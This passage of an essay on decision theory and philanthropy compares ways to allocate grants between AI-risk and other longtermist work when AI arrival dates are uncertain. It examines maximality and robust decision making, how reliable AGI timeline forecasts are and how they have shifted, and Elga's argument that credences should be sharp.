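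C's advantage does not depend entirely on the endpoints of the range. Even if the funder regards every probability from 0 to 1 as credible, C still beats any split that puts more than 40 but less than 50 per cent in A.

This is a problem for anyone who defends an even split as a fair compromise. The foundation's two board members put the chance of early AI at 0.2 and 0.7. The first would rather fund B and the second would rather fund A, so they agree to split the money evenly between the two. But both think this split is worse than C. The first values the split at 5.6 and the second values it at 5.85, while both value C at 6.

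If the funder can give C part of the budget, splits between A and B do worse still. Suppose the funder moves a small sum from A and an equal sum from B to C. Together the two sums were doing as much good as an even split, so the move is an improvement at every probability in the range. The funder can repeat it until either A or B has no money left. A budget with 70 per cent in A and 30 per cent in B, for example, is worse than one with 40 per cent in A and 60 per cent in C. Maximality still permits mixtures of A and C and mixtures of B and C, but it rules out any allocation that hedges by funding both A and B.

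Mogensen points out that maximality can permit either of two options when they are the only ones available, but exclude one of them when a third is added. Here, the new option excludes the even split but not putting everything into A. Minimax regret had a similar oddity, where a rejected proposal changed the division between the other two. The effect seems less troubling here because the new option is better than the one it excludes.

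A more serious fault is that maximality can permit an option that isn't the best choice at any probability. Suppose C achieves only 5.5, and the funder has to put the whole budget into one kind of work. A beats C when *p* is above 0.36 and B beats C when *p* is below 0.42, so at least one of them beats C at every probability. Neither beats C throughout the range, though, so maximality permits C. The "liberal" rule permits an option only if it has the highest expected value at some probability in the range, so it would exclude C. Mogensen objects that the liberal rule forbids the common answers to Ellsberg's urn, which no single probability can explain.

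This fault disappears for a funder who can divide the budget. The maxmin split between A and B guarantees about 5.69, so the funder would spend nothing on C if it were worth 5.5. A date-proof option would have to be worth more than about 5.69 to replace the split.

### Judging grants together

Mogensen also discusses a puzzle from the philosopher Adam Elga, in which a person knows they will be offered two bets, one after the other. One wins $15 if some claim is false and loses $10 if it is true, and the other does the reverse. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5. But if the person's range of probabilities for the claim is wide enough, maximality allows them to refuse both bets and give up the guaranteed $5.

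A foundation could easily do something similar. Suppose it spends half its budget this year and half next year. This year it compares A with C, finds them unranked and funds A. Next year it compares B with C, finds them unranked and funds B. Each decision is permissible under maximality, yet together they produce an even split between A and B, which is worse than funding C twice at every probability in the range. The foundation can avoid this by applying the rule to its whole programme of grants, including what earlier grants have already bought. This is harder if its AI and pandemic teams choose their grants separately, as they would if each had its own bucket.

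### When either option might do harm

Every option considered so far does some good. Mogensen is more worried about cases where nobody knows whether an action helps at all. He compares the Against Malaria Foundation, which at the time could save a young child's life for about $4,500 on GiveWell's estimates, with the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which spends about $7,500 on an experience for a seriously ill child. Other things being equal, saving a life is better than granting a wish. But saving lives may raise the population, or lower it if parents respond by having fewer children, and either change could be good or bad in the long run. Saving lives might also slightly raise or lower the risk of human extinction.

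If the distant future matters as much as many longtermists believe, these indirect effects outweigh the direct ones. Mogensen cites Bostrom's estimate that cutting extinction risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives. A credible range of probabilities for such tiny effects would probably include some that favour Make-A-Wish. If so, maximality doesn't require anyone to prefer the malaria charity. Mogensen admits that he can't prove the range must be this wide and is relying largely on intuition.

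Mogensen expects the same difficulty for work on AI and synthetic biology, because there is so little evidence that such work achieves its ultimate aims. This doubt is in addition to doubt about the arrival date. The table assumes that A and B always help, so maximality rules out leaving the money unspent. If A might do harm, maximality could fail to rule that out.

Splitting a budget between two plans can sometimes be better than doing nothing at any probability of early AI, even when neither plan is on its own. Suppose plan A gains 10 if AI comes early but loses 5 if it comes late, perhaps because a premature alarm discredits the field. Plan B gains 8 if AI comes late but loses 4 if it comes early, because it took scarce specialists away from AI safety. If the probability of early AI is 0.2, A's expected value is −2, and if it is 0.7, B's is −0.4. Each plan is therefore worse than doing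 nothing at some probabilities. An even split gains 3 if AI comes early and 1.5 if it comes late, so it is better than doing nothing whatever the probability.

One objection to this kind of hedging assumes that all effects can be added on one scale and that all parts of a portfolio can turn out at their worst together. The portfolio's worst result is then the sum of its parts' worst results. If that sum is above zero, at least one part must have a worst result above zero, so the funder could have funded that part alone and needed no hedge.

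The objection is correct under its assumptions, but the second assumption fails here. A does badly when AI comes late and B does badly when AI comes early. The even split works because only one of these can happen. A funder hedging against separate doubts, such as how one programme affects farmed animals and how another affects wild animals, can't rely on this and would need another reason to split, such as having no common scale on which to add the effects.

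Even if a hedge succeeds, it doesn't follow that the funder should diversify. In the new example, moving money from B to A helps if AI comes early and hurts if it comes late, and the net effect still changes sign within the range, at about 0.48. So maximality rules out doing nothing but still permits putting everything into A. To insist on the hedge, the funder would have to treat doing nothing as a special benchmark, and it is hard to see why someone who cares only about the outcome for humanity should do that.

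### Testing plans against many futures

Philosophers usually start with a list of options and ask which ones a rule permits. Robust decision making, a method that researchers at RAND developed, puts more effort into improving the list. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, describe it as running the usual analysis backwards. Analysts start with a plan and look for the conditions under which it fails. The work goes round in a cycle:

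1. The people involved in the decision agree on their goals, the plans to consider and the main uncertainties.
2. Analysts run a computer model of each plan hundreds or thousands of times, with different assumptions each time.
3. They search the results for the combinations of conditions that make a plan fail.
4. The decision-makers compare the costs and benefits of changing the plan, and either accept it or revise it and start again.

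The Inland Empire Utilities Agency, for example, supplies water in Southern California. Its 2005 plan relied on using 75 per cent more groundwater and 600 per cent more recycled water, but did not account for climate change. RAND tested the plan in 200 cases running to 2030. The agency counted a case as a failure if the total cost, including the cost of water shortages, was at least 20 per cent above the original best estimate. The plan failed in about 120 of the 200 cases.

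The failures came from three of the six uncertain quantities, and only when they combined: rainfall fell by at least 10 per cent, the share of rain soaking into the ground fell by at least 3 per cent, and climate change harmed imported water supplies more than expected. The agency could then work on that specific weakness. Failures fell to about 30 when the plan kept the same first steps but had the agency check supply against demand every five years and act if the gap grew too large. The agency eventually chose a version that also expanded recycling and the storage of water for dry years, which had 25 failures.

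In 2007, analysts used the same method when the United States Congress was debating whether to renew federal terrorism insurance. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury expected the programme to cost taxpayers money. They had assumed that, without it, Congress would pay nothing to uninsured owners after a large attack. Lempert and colleagues report that almost any other assumption would have reversed the conclusion. The analysts could show that the official conclusion depended on an extreme case without predicting how a future Congress would behave.

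The funder can use the same approach and ask what it would have to believe to reject C. It should prefer A if it thinks the chance of early AI is above 3/7, or about 43 per cent, and B if it thinks the chance is below a third. A board may find it easier to discuss whether the chance is above 43 per cent than to agree on a number. This won't always help, though, and the funder's best guess of 50 per cent is uncomfortably close to that threshold.

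Revising a plan often means delaying part of it. Suppose the funder spends half the budget on C now and keeps the rest until there are clear signs of whether AI is coming early. If the signs are reliable and money spent late on A still does 6 units of good per budget, the plan achieves 6 in the early case, where the second half goes to A, and 7 in the late case, where it goes to B. That is at least as good as C in both cases. But if the warning comes so late that A's figure drops to 4, the plan achieves only 5 in the early case. Its expected value at a 0.7 probability of early AI is then 5.6, and it no longer beats C throughout the range. A funder watching for early AI may get much less notice than the water agency, which could check its supplies every five years and still have plenty of time to respond.

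The method also still depends partly on judgments about probability, even though it is presented as an alternative to "predict-then-act". A plan that fails in 25 of 200 cases looks better than one that fails in 120 only if the cases deserve roughly equal attention. The choice of which cases to run, and how many of each, therefore partly takes the place of a probability distribution. The analysts also need a model that connects plans to results. A water agency has decades of records on rain and groundwater, but nobody has comparable data on how a grant affects the risk of extinction, so a simulation of the funder's problem would depend on payoffs at least as doubtful as the 0.5.

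### Robust planning for AI

RAND has recently applied this way of thinking to artificial general intelligence (AGI). In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) define AGI as AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. They advise planners to use forecasts to build scenarios rather than optimise for one date. Military planners already prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is.

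Sarma and colleagues separate investments that would be valuable whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050 from policies that make sense only for some arrival dates. The first group includes technical expertise in government, the capacity to evaluate AI systems and track their progress, and forums for international coordination. The second includes strict near-term safety requirements, which depend on AI arriving early, and waiting to see what happens to jobs, which depends on it arriving late.

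The first group is the closest thing to C in current policy writing, but its value probably depends on when AI arrives. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that many of these preparations may not mature in time if AI arrives by 2029, as some leaders of AI companies expect. In the example, if C achieves 6 in the late case but only 5.7 in the early one, it no longer excludes the even split. If its early figure falls below 5.2, it excludes no split.

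They also warn that the danger of being unprepared doesn't justify unlimited precaution. Money spent on a remote scenario isn't available for present problems, and a badly designed rule can entrench large companies or block useful research. Doing some good at every date isn't enough to recommend a project, because it may still do less good than the alternatives at every date, in which case maximality would discard it.

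Other recent proposals apply the idea to institutions:

- Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to prioritise avoiding disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course it takes, and to keep its later options open.
- *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) recommends that regulators be able to act early, scale up their response and adjust it as conditions change.
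- Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, proposes a public registry in which AI companies, cloud providers and government agencies would file plans for specified emergencies. Each plan would state what would trigger action, what the organisation would do and what resources it had set aside. The registry's staff could then look for gaps and conflicts before a crisis.

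These are mainly arguments for robustness, without simulations like those that produced the water agency's numbers. *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI* proposes software that would run such simulations, testing the plans of AI-governance think tanks against tens of thousands of scenarios. Its author knew of nobody doing this for AI governance. The paper concedes that if several think tanks relied on the same model, they could all fail for the same reason, and that governments and companies may keep the most useful warning signs secret until there is almost no time left to react.

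Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, adds the political argument that relying on predictions can undermine trust in experts when surprises are certain. This argument seems more relevant to a government, which needs public support, than to a private foundation, though a divided board might also find it easier to agree on a plan than on a forecast.

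### Choosing among what is left

The obvious objection to maximality is that it permits too much. A foundation has to spend its money, and before C was available the rule gave it no way to choose between A and B. Defenders can reply that the evidence didn't favor either one, and that a decision rule shouldn't obscure this. They can add that what the rule permits depends on how hard the funder has looked for alternatives, since adding C was enough to exclude every mixture of A and B.

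That is a fair defence of maximality as a first step, but the funder still needs a second one. With A, B and C all available and returns proportional to spending, the main candidates give different answers:

| How the funder chooses | Share to A | Share to B | Share to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest expected value at the best guess of 0.5 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Maxmin over the range 0.2 to 0.7 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
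| Minimax regret over the same range | 31% | 0% | 69% |

If the funder uses the best guess, the first step makes no difference, and the funder makes the same choice as someone who maximised expected value from the start. The option that is best at 0.5 can't be worse than another option at every probability, so maximality never excludes it.

Climate researchers often judge policies by regret, which is how far a policy falls short of the best achievable result under a given model. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) uses minimax regret to choose a policy across several climate-economic models. As the title indicates, this leads to faster emissions cuts, so a robust plan isn't necessarily a moderate one. The study also tries minimising average regret. Because the best achievable result under each model is fixed, this is the same as maximising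 average performance with equal weight on every model. A planner who averages regret is therefore relying on a single set of probabilities again.

A funder could instead set a minimum standard, for example that the budget must achieve at least 5.5 whenever AI arrives. C passes easily, and a budget otherwise spent on C still passes with up to about 17 per cent in A or 12 per cent in B. The funder could then choose among these budgets using factors the table leaves out, such as which field's staff could most easily move to other work if the forecasts changed. This is probably closer to how foundations decide than any of the formulas, but someone has to justify the choice of 5.5, and a minimum of 6 would leave only C.

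Supporters of fixed shares could propose their own rule for the second step, which is to divide the money equally between the timeline views when the evidence doesn't rank the options. Maximality allows this if A and B are the only choices. But when C is also available, the early-arrival bucket would still spend everything on A and the late-arrival bucket everything on B, so neither would fund C.

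## How reliable are forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive?

The funder's range of 0.2 to 0.7 was an assumption, but real forecasts disagree by about as much. If "early" means by the end of 2039, three sets of forecasts from the first half of 2026 put the chance of early arrival at roughly 0.2, just over 0.5, and at least 0.76. The break-even credence of about 0.385 lies between the first two, so the choice between A and B depends on which forecasts the funder believes.

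### How far apart the forecasts are

The middle figure is Ord's, since his median is 2038. The highest comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project. Ord's essay for Forethought reproduces Kokotajlo's distribution for when AI will equal or surpass the best human experts at almost every kind of mental work. The distribution peaks in 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27 per cent chance of arrival by then. He gave 28 per cent to the current US presidential term, 35 per cent to the next and 13 per cent to the one after that, for a total of 76 per cent by January 2037.

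The lowest figure comes from *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026), which reports forecasts by a standing panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and others. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. AGI was defined as a commercially available system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of their useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of their labour.

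| Forecast | Made | Milestone | Median | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | March 2026 | Could take over the world if its goals were bad, and is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress | 2038 | 80% interval of 3 to 100 years |
| Kokotajlo | Reported March 2026 | Matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2030 | 80% interval from 2027 to after 2050 |
| Panel, experts | April–May 2026 | AGI as the panel defines it | 2050, if it comes before 2100 | 25% by 2039, 75% by 2065, on the same condition |
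| Panel, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | 2047, if it comes before 2100 | 80% chance that it comes before 2100 |

Superforecasters are people with an excellent record on earlier forecasting questions. The panel's dates look earlier than they are, because they leave out the 20 per cent chance that AGI doesn't come this century. If we include it, the experts' chance by 2039 falls from 25 to 20 per cent and their median moves to about 2057. (That's approximate, since it combines the medians of separate answers.)

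The forecasts are for different milestones, so some of the gap between them may not be real disagreement. But each forecaster is also very unsure. Ord notes that in a 2023 collection of leading estimates, every 80 per cent interval was at least 50 years wide.

### Forecasts that keep moving

Over a five-year period, the average expected wait for AGI on Metaculus fell from about 50 years to about 5. The passage of time accounts for five years of that drop, so the expected date moved about 40 years earlier. A funder who had built a long-term plan around the first estimate would have had to discard the plan within those five years.

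Forecasts have since moved both later and earlier. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* tracks individual forecasters, because an average can shift when different people start forecasting, even if no one changes their forecast. Kokotajlo and his colleagues Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic moved their dates later during 2025. In 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland moved theirs earlier again.

In *AI 2027* (2025), Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues describe a scenario in which AI automates its own development and becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027. They called 2027 their most likely year, though their medians were somewhat later. A year later, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave dates for an "Automated Coder", the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In about three months,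 Kokotajlo's median had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

A larger revision came on 10 November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all predicted that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development much. This milestone is reached when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In August Kokotajlo, the group member who expected it soonest, had given it an even chance of arriving before 2029. The group's individual forecasts now give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI matching top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. In the distribution Ord reported in March, Kokotajlo gave such AI only a 28 per cent chance of arriving by January 2029.

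Forecasters should revise their forecasts when new evidence arrives, but the direction of the revisions should not be predictable. Someone who expects their median to be earlier next year should move it now. In hindsight, the long shift toward earlier dates on Metaculus looks predictable, but anyone who assumed it would continue would have wrongly expected Kokotajlo and Lifland to move their dates earlier in 2025.

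### What people can score so far

Narayanan and Kapoor thought forecasters could build a track record on AI milestones, and they now have a short one. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 included several AI questions whose outcomes are now known, and the Forecasting Research Institute reviewed the forecasts in 2025. In July that year, AI systems reached a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average, the tournament's superforecasters had put the chance of this happening by 2025 at 2.3 per cent, and its AI experts had put it at 8.6 per cent. The median date was 2035 among superforecasters and 2030 among experts. Across this question and three standard AI tests, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7 per cent to what happened, compared with 24.6 per cent for the experts.

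Both groups therefore underestimated the pace of progress, the superforecasters more so. The newer panel has made the same kind of error. In spring 2026 it forecast AI time horizons as measured by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. A time horizon is the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that an AI completes at a given success rate. At an 80 per cent success rate, the longest horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

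The AI 2027 scenario erred in the opposite direction, predicting faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared their scenario with events and found that the measurable quantities had advanced at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75 per cent. Most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. Overall, this is a respectable result for such specific claims.

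The forecasts then proved too slow. In early November METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues converted this into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had assigned a probability of under 4 per cent to an acceleration that large by November.

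One surprise of that size doesn't prove that a forecaster is badly calibrated. But a funder can't correct for these errors by shifting every date in one direction, because the broad panels have fairly consistently underestimated the speed of AI progress, while the specialists have erred in both directions within two years. These results also all concern intermediate milestones. Nobody can yet score a forecast of transformative AI itself, and a person who is good at predicting time horizons may be poor at judging what they mean for the world.

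### How a model's assumptions set the date

In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), the pseudonymous physicist titotal examined the calculations behind the scenario. One calculation extrapolated METR's time horizons until AI could do the work of an excellent programmer. In one version, each doubling of the horizon took 10 per cent less time than the one before. titotal argued that the forecasters had too little evidence for such a curve, and that it produced an early date almost regardless of AI's starting abilities.

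The arithmetic is easy to check. If the first doubling takes *T* months and each later one takes 10 per cent less, then *n* doublings take

10*T*(1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

The total time never exceeds 10*T*, however many doublings AI needs. If the first doubling takes four months, AI would reach any horizon, even a million years, within 40 months.

The table below applies this to more recent figures. It starts from the 1.5-hour horizon of April 2026 and counts 2,000 hours as a year of work. The thresholds and doubling times are Kokotajlo's median estimates before and after his April revision, when he lowered his estimate of the horizon required for an Automated Coder from three years to one. The rest simplifies the AI Futures Project's model, which has many more parts.

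| Horizon needed | First doubling time | Wait if doubling time stays constant | Wait if each doubling is 10% quicker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 5.5 months | 66 months | 39 months |
| 1 year | 5.5 months | 57 months | 37 months |
| 3 years | 4 months | 48 months | 29 months |
| 1 year | 4 months | 42 months | 27 months |

The dates run from mid-2028 to late 2031, though all come from the same measurement. They depend more on the shape of the curve than on the horizon AI has to reach. The accelerating dates also depend little on the starting horizon, which is titotal's objection. If AI had started at 1.5 minutes instead of 1.5 hours, the last row's accelerating date would be only six months later, while its constant-doubling date would be nearly two years later.

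The forecasters corrected some errors that titotal had found but defended the accelerating curve. They argued that an AI able to do anything a person can do, however long it takes, has no upper limit on its horizon. A horizon that doubles at a steady rate never becomes unlimited, so growth must speed up at some point. I think this is right, but it doesn't show when the speeding up begins or whether 10 per cent is close to the true figure.

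By August 2026 the AI Futures Project's forecasters had conceded that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does, and that disagreement over how far the trend accelerates can produce vastly different predictions. Their 2025 model predicted December 2028 for a milestone slightly stronger than the Automated Coder, but Lifland chose 2030 to allow for unknown mistakes, and he now thinks his date looks better. In a February 2026 piece listed in METR's *Notes*, METR's Thomas Kwa reduced a version of the AI Futures Project's later model to eight parameters. The simplified model predicted that 99 per cent of AI research and development would be automated by about 2032.

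### A trend that changed

Even a well-measured trend can change abruptly. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist released the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before any further training, and proposed it as a shared measure for AI companies (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data for METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. At the new rate, nine months bring as much improvement as five years did at the old one. A forecast made in January 2026 by extending the old line would have greatly underestimated the improvement by autumn.

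The bend's implications for arrival dates depend on its cause. If AI has begun to speed up its own development, the line may stay this steep or get steeper. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) instead suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the drop reflects catching up, and the old slope could return.

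The bend may also be specific to this measure. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to solve problems and write code. Two broader capability indices show no matching bend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report on a later METR note. METR tentatively attributes the mismatch to differences in how much models gain from longer output.

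The AI Futures Project's November revision faces a similar dispute, because its biggest single source was METR's estimate for Anthropic. The blogger nostalgebraist observes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled once, in 2024, when reasoning models appeared, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Anthropic may have gotten the same boost later, in which case AI assistance explains much less of the acceleration than the new forecasts assume.

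Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, goes further and rejects the extrapolations, using data on how OpenAI and Google staff use AI. Extrapolated benchmark scores implied that by 1 September the best models could do 26.7-hour tasks at 80 per cent success. Naam's central estimate from OpenAI's internal work is 133 times shorter, or about 12 minutes. The comparison has weaknesses. For example, some of the real tasks may have been impossible, and Anthropic may be well ahead of both companies. But within two weeks of each other, informed people used new evidence from inside AI companies to argue for very different dates.

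### What counts as arrival

In autumn 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Grace and colleagues, reports their answers to two versions of almost the same question. Some researchers estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast gave a 10 per cent chance by 2027 and a 50 per cent chance by 2047. Others estimated when machines would be able to do the work of every occupation better and more cheaply. Their combined forecast gave a 10 per cent chance by 2037 and a 50 per cent chance by 2116.

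A machine that does every task better than people can presumably do every job, so the forecast date for automating every job should not be later than the date for such a machine, let alone 69 years later. In the 2022 survey, the two median dates were 2060 for the machine and 2164 for the jobs. All four forecasts are now old, and many of the respondents have probably changed their minds. Their answers probably still depend on how the question is worded, because it asks them to imagine something they have no settled picture of.

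The 2026 panel's question asks when most panellists will agree that AGI exists, so it calls for a forecast about people's judgement as well as about machines. A footnote also describes the milestone as beating top human performance, a higher bar than the 90th percentile in the main text. The panel's organisers had previously misreported predictions about the panel's own later judgement, and they corrected the error after titotal explained it, according to the discussion beneath Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

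Comparisons between individual forecasters are imprecise too. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, put several of them on one chart under a single definition of AGI and admitted that for some this was "a bit of a stretch". Company leaders are often vaguer. In January 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely come in 2026 or 2027. The company's prediction was too vague to test, so Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* supplied a precise version and gave it about a 6 per cent chance of coming true.

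Until August 2026 the AI Futures Project had also left it unclear whether its dates were for when AI would actually arrive or for when it would arrive if everyone went as fast as the technology allowed. The forecasters chose the full-speed dates, but a funder needs to know when AI will actually arrive. If there is a 65 per cent chance of AI by some date at full speed, but also a one-in-four chance that governments or companies delay it past that date, the chance that it arrives by then is 0.65 × 0.75, or about 49 per cent.

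### What a wider distribution repairs

A broad probability distribution can represent a wide spread of possible arrival dates well. In an earlier round of the expert panel, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that about half of the variation in the forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and half from disagreement between experts. Averaging the experts' distributions captures both. A wide spread also doesn't justify imprecise credences. The outcomes of a fair die are widely spread, but each has a probability of exactly one in six.

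The funder still has to decide how much weight to give each forecast. With equal weights, the three chances of arrival by 2039 (0.2, 0.5 and 0.76) average 0.49, so the funder picks A. Leaving out Kokotajlo's forecast lowers the average to 0.35, and the funder picks B. Leaving out only the panel's forecast raises it to 0.63, and the funder still picks A. The forecasters' scores so far don't settle which forecasts to include, since the panel has predicted slower progress than occurred, and Kokotajlo's group has predicted both faster and slower progress than occurred.

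Bias is harder to repair, because widening a distribution around its median doesn't move the median. If the true median is ten years earlier, a wider curve will give the early years more probability but will still be centred on the wrong date. Widening also favours AI-risk work (A) over B in this example, even when the forecaster does it out of modesty, because it pulls the chance of arrival by any given year towards 50 per cent, which is above the break-even credence. Enough widening would move a funder who accepts the panel's 20 per cent from B to A, but no amount would move a funder who accepts Kokotajlo's figures from A to B.

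A vague forecasting question should be replaced with one about the event that would change the value of the grants. If forecasts exist only for other milestones, the funder has to guess how far apart the two dates will be. Widening the probability distribution can account for that guess but doesn't make it more accurate.

The best support for imprecise credences is that the evidence sometimes doesn't determine how much weight each possibility should get. Nobody has good grounds for saying how likely it is that time horizons will keep accelerating, or that the February bend in OpenAI's loss was a catch-up. Forecasters' own estimates can also be unstable. One forecaster, commenting on the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, described their views, then rechecked their numbers and withdrew the description, adding that the views "aren't that stable on reflection". A range represents such views more accurately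 than a single probability of 0.49, though that doesn't settle what a funder should do with the range.

### What the forecasts still rule out

Some of the inputs are more reliable than the dispute suggests. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete each task. A systematic error could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. The doubling time matters most for forecasting dates. A factor of 2.3 is only 1.2 doublings, so if each doubling takes four months, an error of that size shifts the arrival date by about five months.

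Doubling times change. *METR Time Horizons now 10x/year* estimates that time horizons have recently grown about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and predicts that this growth will slow again. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures. But *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that none of these measures has a natural scale, so apparent acceleration can come from how people built the tests.

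Agreement between methods makes a forecast slightly more credible. In August the AI Futures Project estimated the Automated Coder's date from time horizons, from how much AI speeds up programmers, and from AI companies' revenue, and the three results were close. But the same few people chose the inputs for all three, and they acknowledged that they might have leaned unconsciously towards their existing views. Forecasters who share a model can also disagree, as Kokotajlo and Lifland did. In the comments on the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a reader pointed out that their forecasts had not drawn closer together, and Lifland agreed that this was somewhat concerning. By November, strong new evidence had brought their forecasts for a Superhuman AI Researcher together, with both expecting it in 2027.

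The remaining disagreement matters to a funder if the forecasts fall on both sides of the break-even credence, as they do in the running example. But suppose B achieved only 4 in the late case instead of 8, because other donors had already made the best pandemic and nuclear grants. The break-even credence would fall to 1/9, or about 11 per cent. The panel, Ord and Kokotajlo all give early AI a higher probability than that, so a funder could choose A without deciding which of them to trust.

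## Must a rational planner settle on one probability?

If B still achieves 8 in the late case, the forecasts fall on both sides of the break-even credence, and the funder has to either average them or keep the whole range. Supporters of a single probability think keeping a range is irrational, because people who do so will sometimes miss out on good they could have achieved without sacrificing anything. Supporters of a range say it is irrational to settle on one number, since that means claiming knowledge nobody has. Both sides are asking what someone with unlimited time and computing power should believe when the evidence is thin, so the dispute isn't about human limitations.

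### The sure-thing principle

People who choose bets I and IV from Ellsberg's urn violate Savage's sure-thing principle, under which a payoff shared by two options shouldn't affect the choice between them. The principle is appealing because of what would happen if the player could first learn whether the ball is yellow. If it is, III and IV are worth the same. If it isn't, III pays on red and IV pays on black, just as I and II do. So anyone who prefers I to II seems to have a reason to choose III over IV, and no reason to choose IV.

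The usual defence of choosing IV is that the shared payoff does matter, because it makes the odds known for bet IV and unknown for bet III. This describes IV's appeal well, but it justifies the choice only if known odds are worth having for their own sake, which Savage's supporters deny.

The economists Al-Najjar and Weinstein, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities*, offer a less flattering explanation of Ellsberg's results. In everyday life, a person who offers a bet often knows something the other side doesn't, so people learn to avoid odds that someone could rig. If they are right, the results give a funder little guidance, because nobody is choosing AI's arrival date to exploit the funder.

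### Elga's two bets

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, tried to show that keeping a range of probabilities can cost money, which may seem a more serious problem than breaking an axiom. He imagines a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. Asked how likely it is that the next object will be toothpaste, many people would want to give a range, such as 10 to 80 per cent.

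His argument uses the two bets that Mogensen discusses, one offered straight after the other. Here the claim is that AI will come early.

| Bet | AI comes early | AI comes late |
|---|---|---|
| Late bet | lose $10 | win $15 |
| Early bet | win $15 | lose $10 |
| Both | win $5 | win $5 |

The person knows that both bets are coming, cares only about money and learns nothing new between them. If *p* is the probability of early AI, the late bet has an expected value of 15 − 25*p* dollars and the early bet has one of 25*p* − 10. Someone with a single probability takes the late bet if *p* is below 0.6 and the early bet if *p* is above 0.4, so they always take at least one. As *p* rises from 0.2 to 0.7, the funder's range, the late bet's expected value falls from $10 to −$2.50 and the early bet's rises from −$5 to $7.50. Because either bet could have a negative expected value, many decision rules,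 including maximality, let the funder refuse both.

Elga assumes only that a perfectly rational person wouldn't refuse both bets. Someone who is 90 per cent sure that AI will come early does better, on average, by taking the early bet alone.

Elga considers several ways to defend the use of probability ranges. The funder could bet according to the midpoint, 0.45, but a person who thinks 0.45 is too exact to believe should also think it too exact to bet on. Alternatively, refusing the late bet could narrow the funder's range to 0.6 to 0.7, which would make the early bet attractive. Elga objects that, by the same logic, putting on a raincoat would make a person more confident that it will rain.

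Another defense of using a range of probabilities keeps the range but requires the two choices to be consistent with each other. Elga replies with the example of Sally, who cares only about money. Once she has refused one bet, the other offers her exactly the same payoffs as if it were the only bet she had ever seen. He sees no reason why the requirements of rationality should differ between the two situations.

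This is probably the weakest step in his argument. In *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, Bradley and Steele (2014) argue that a person with imprecise beliefs can still make reasonable sequences of decisions. In *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, Chandler also denies that Elga has established his principle.

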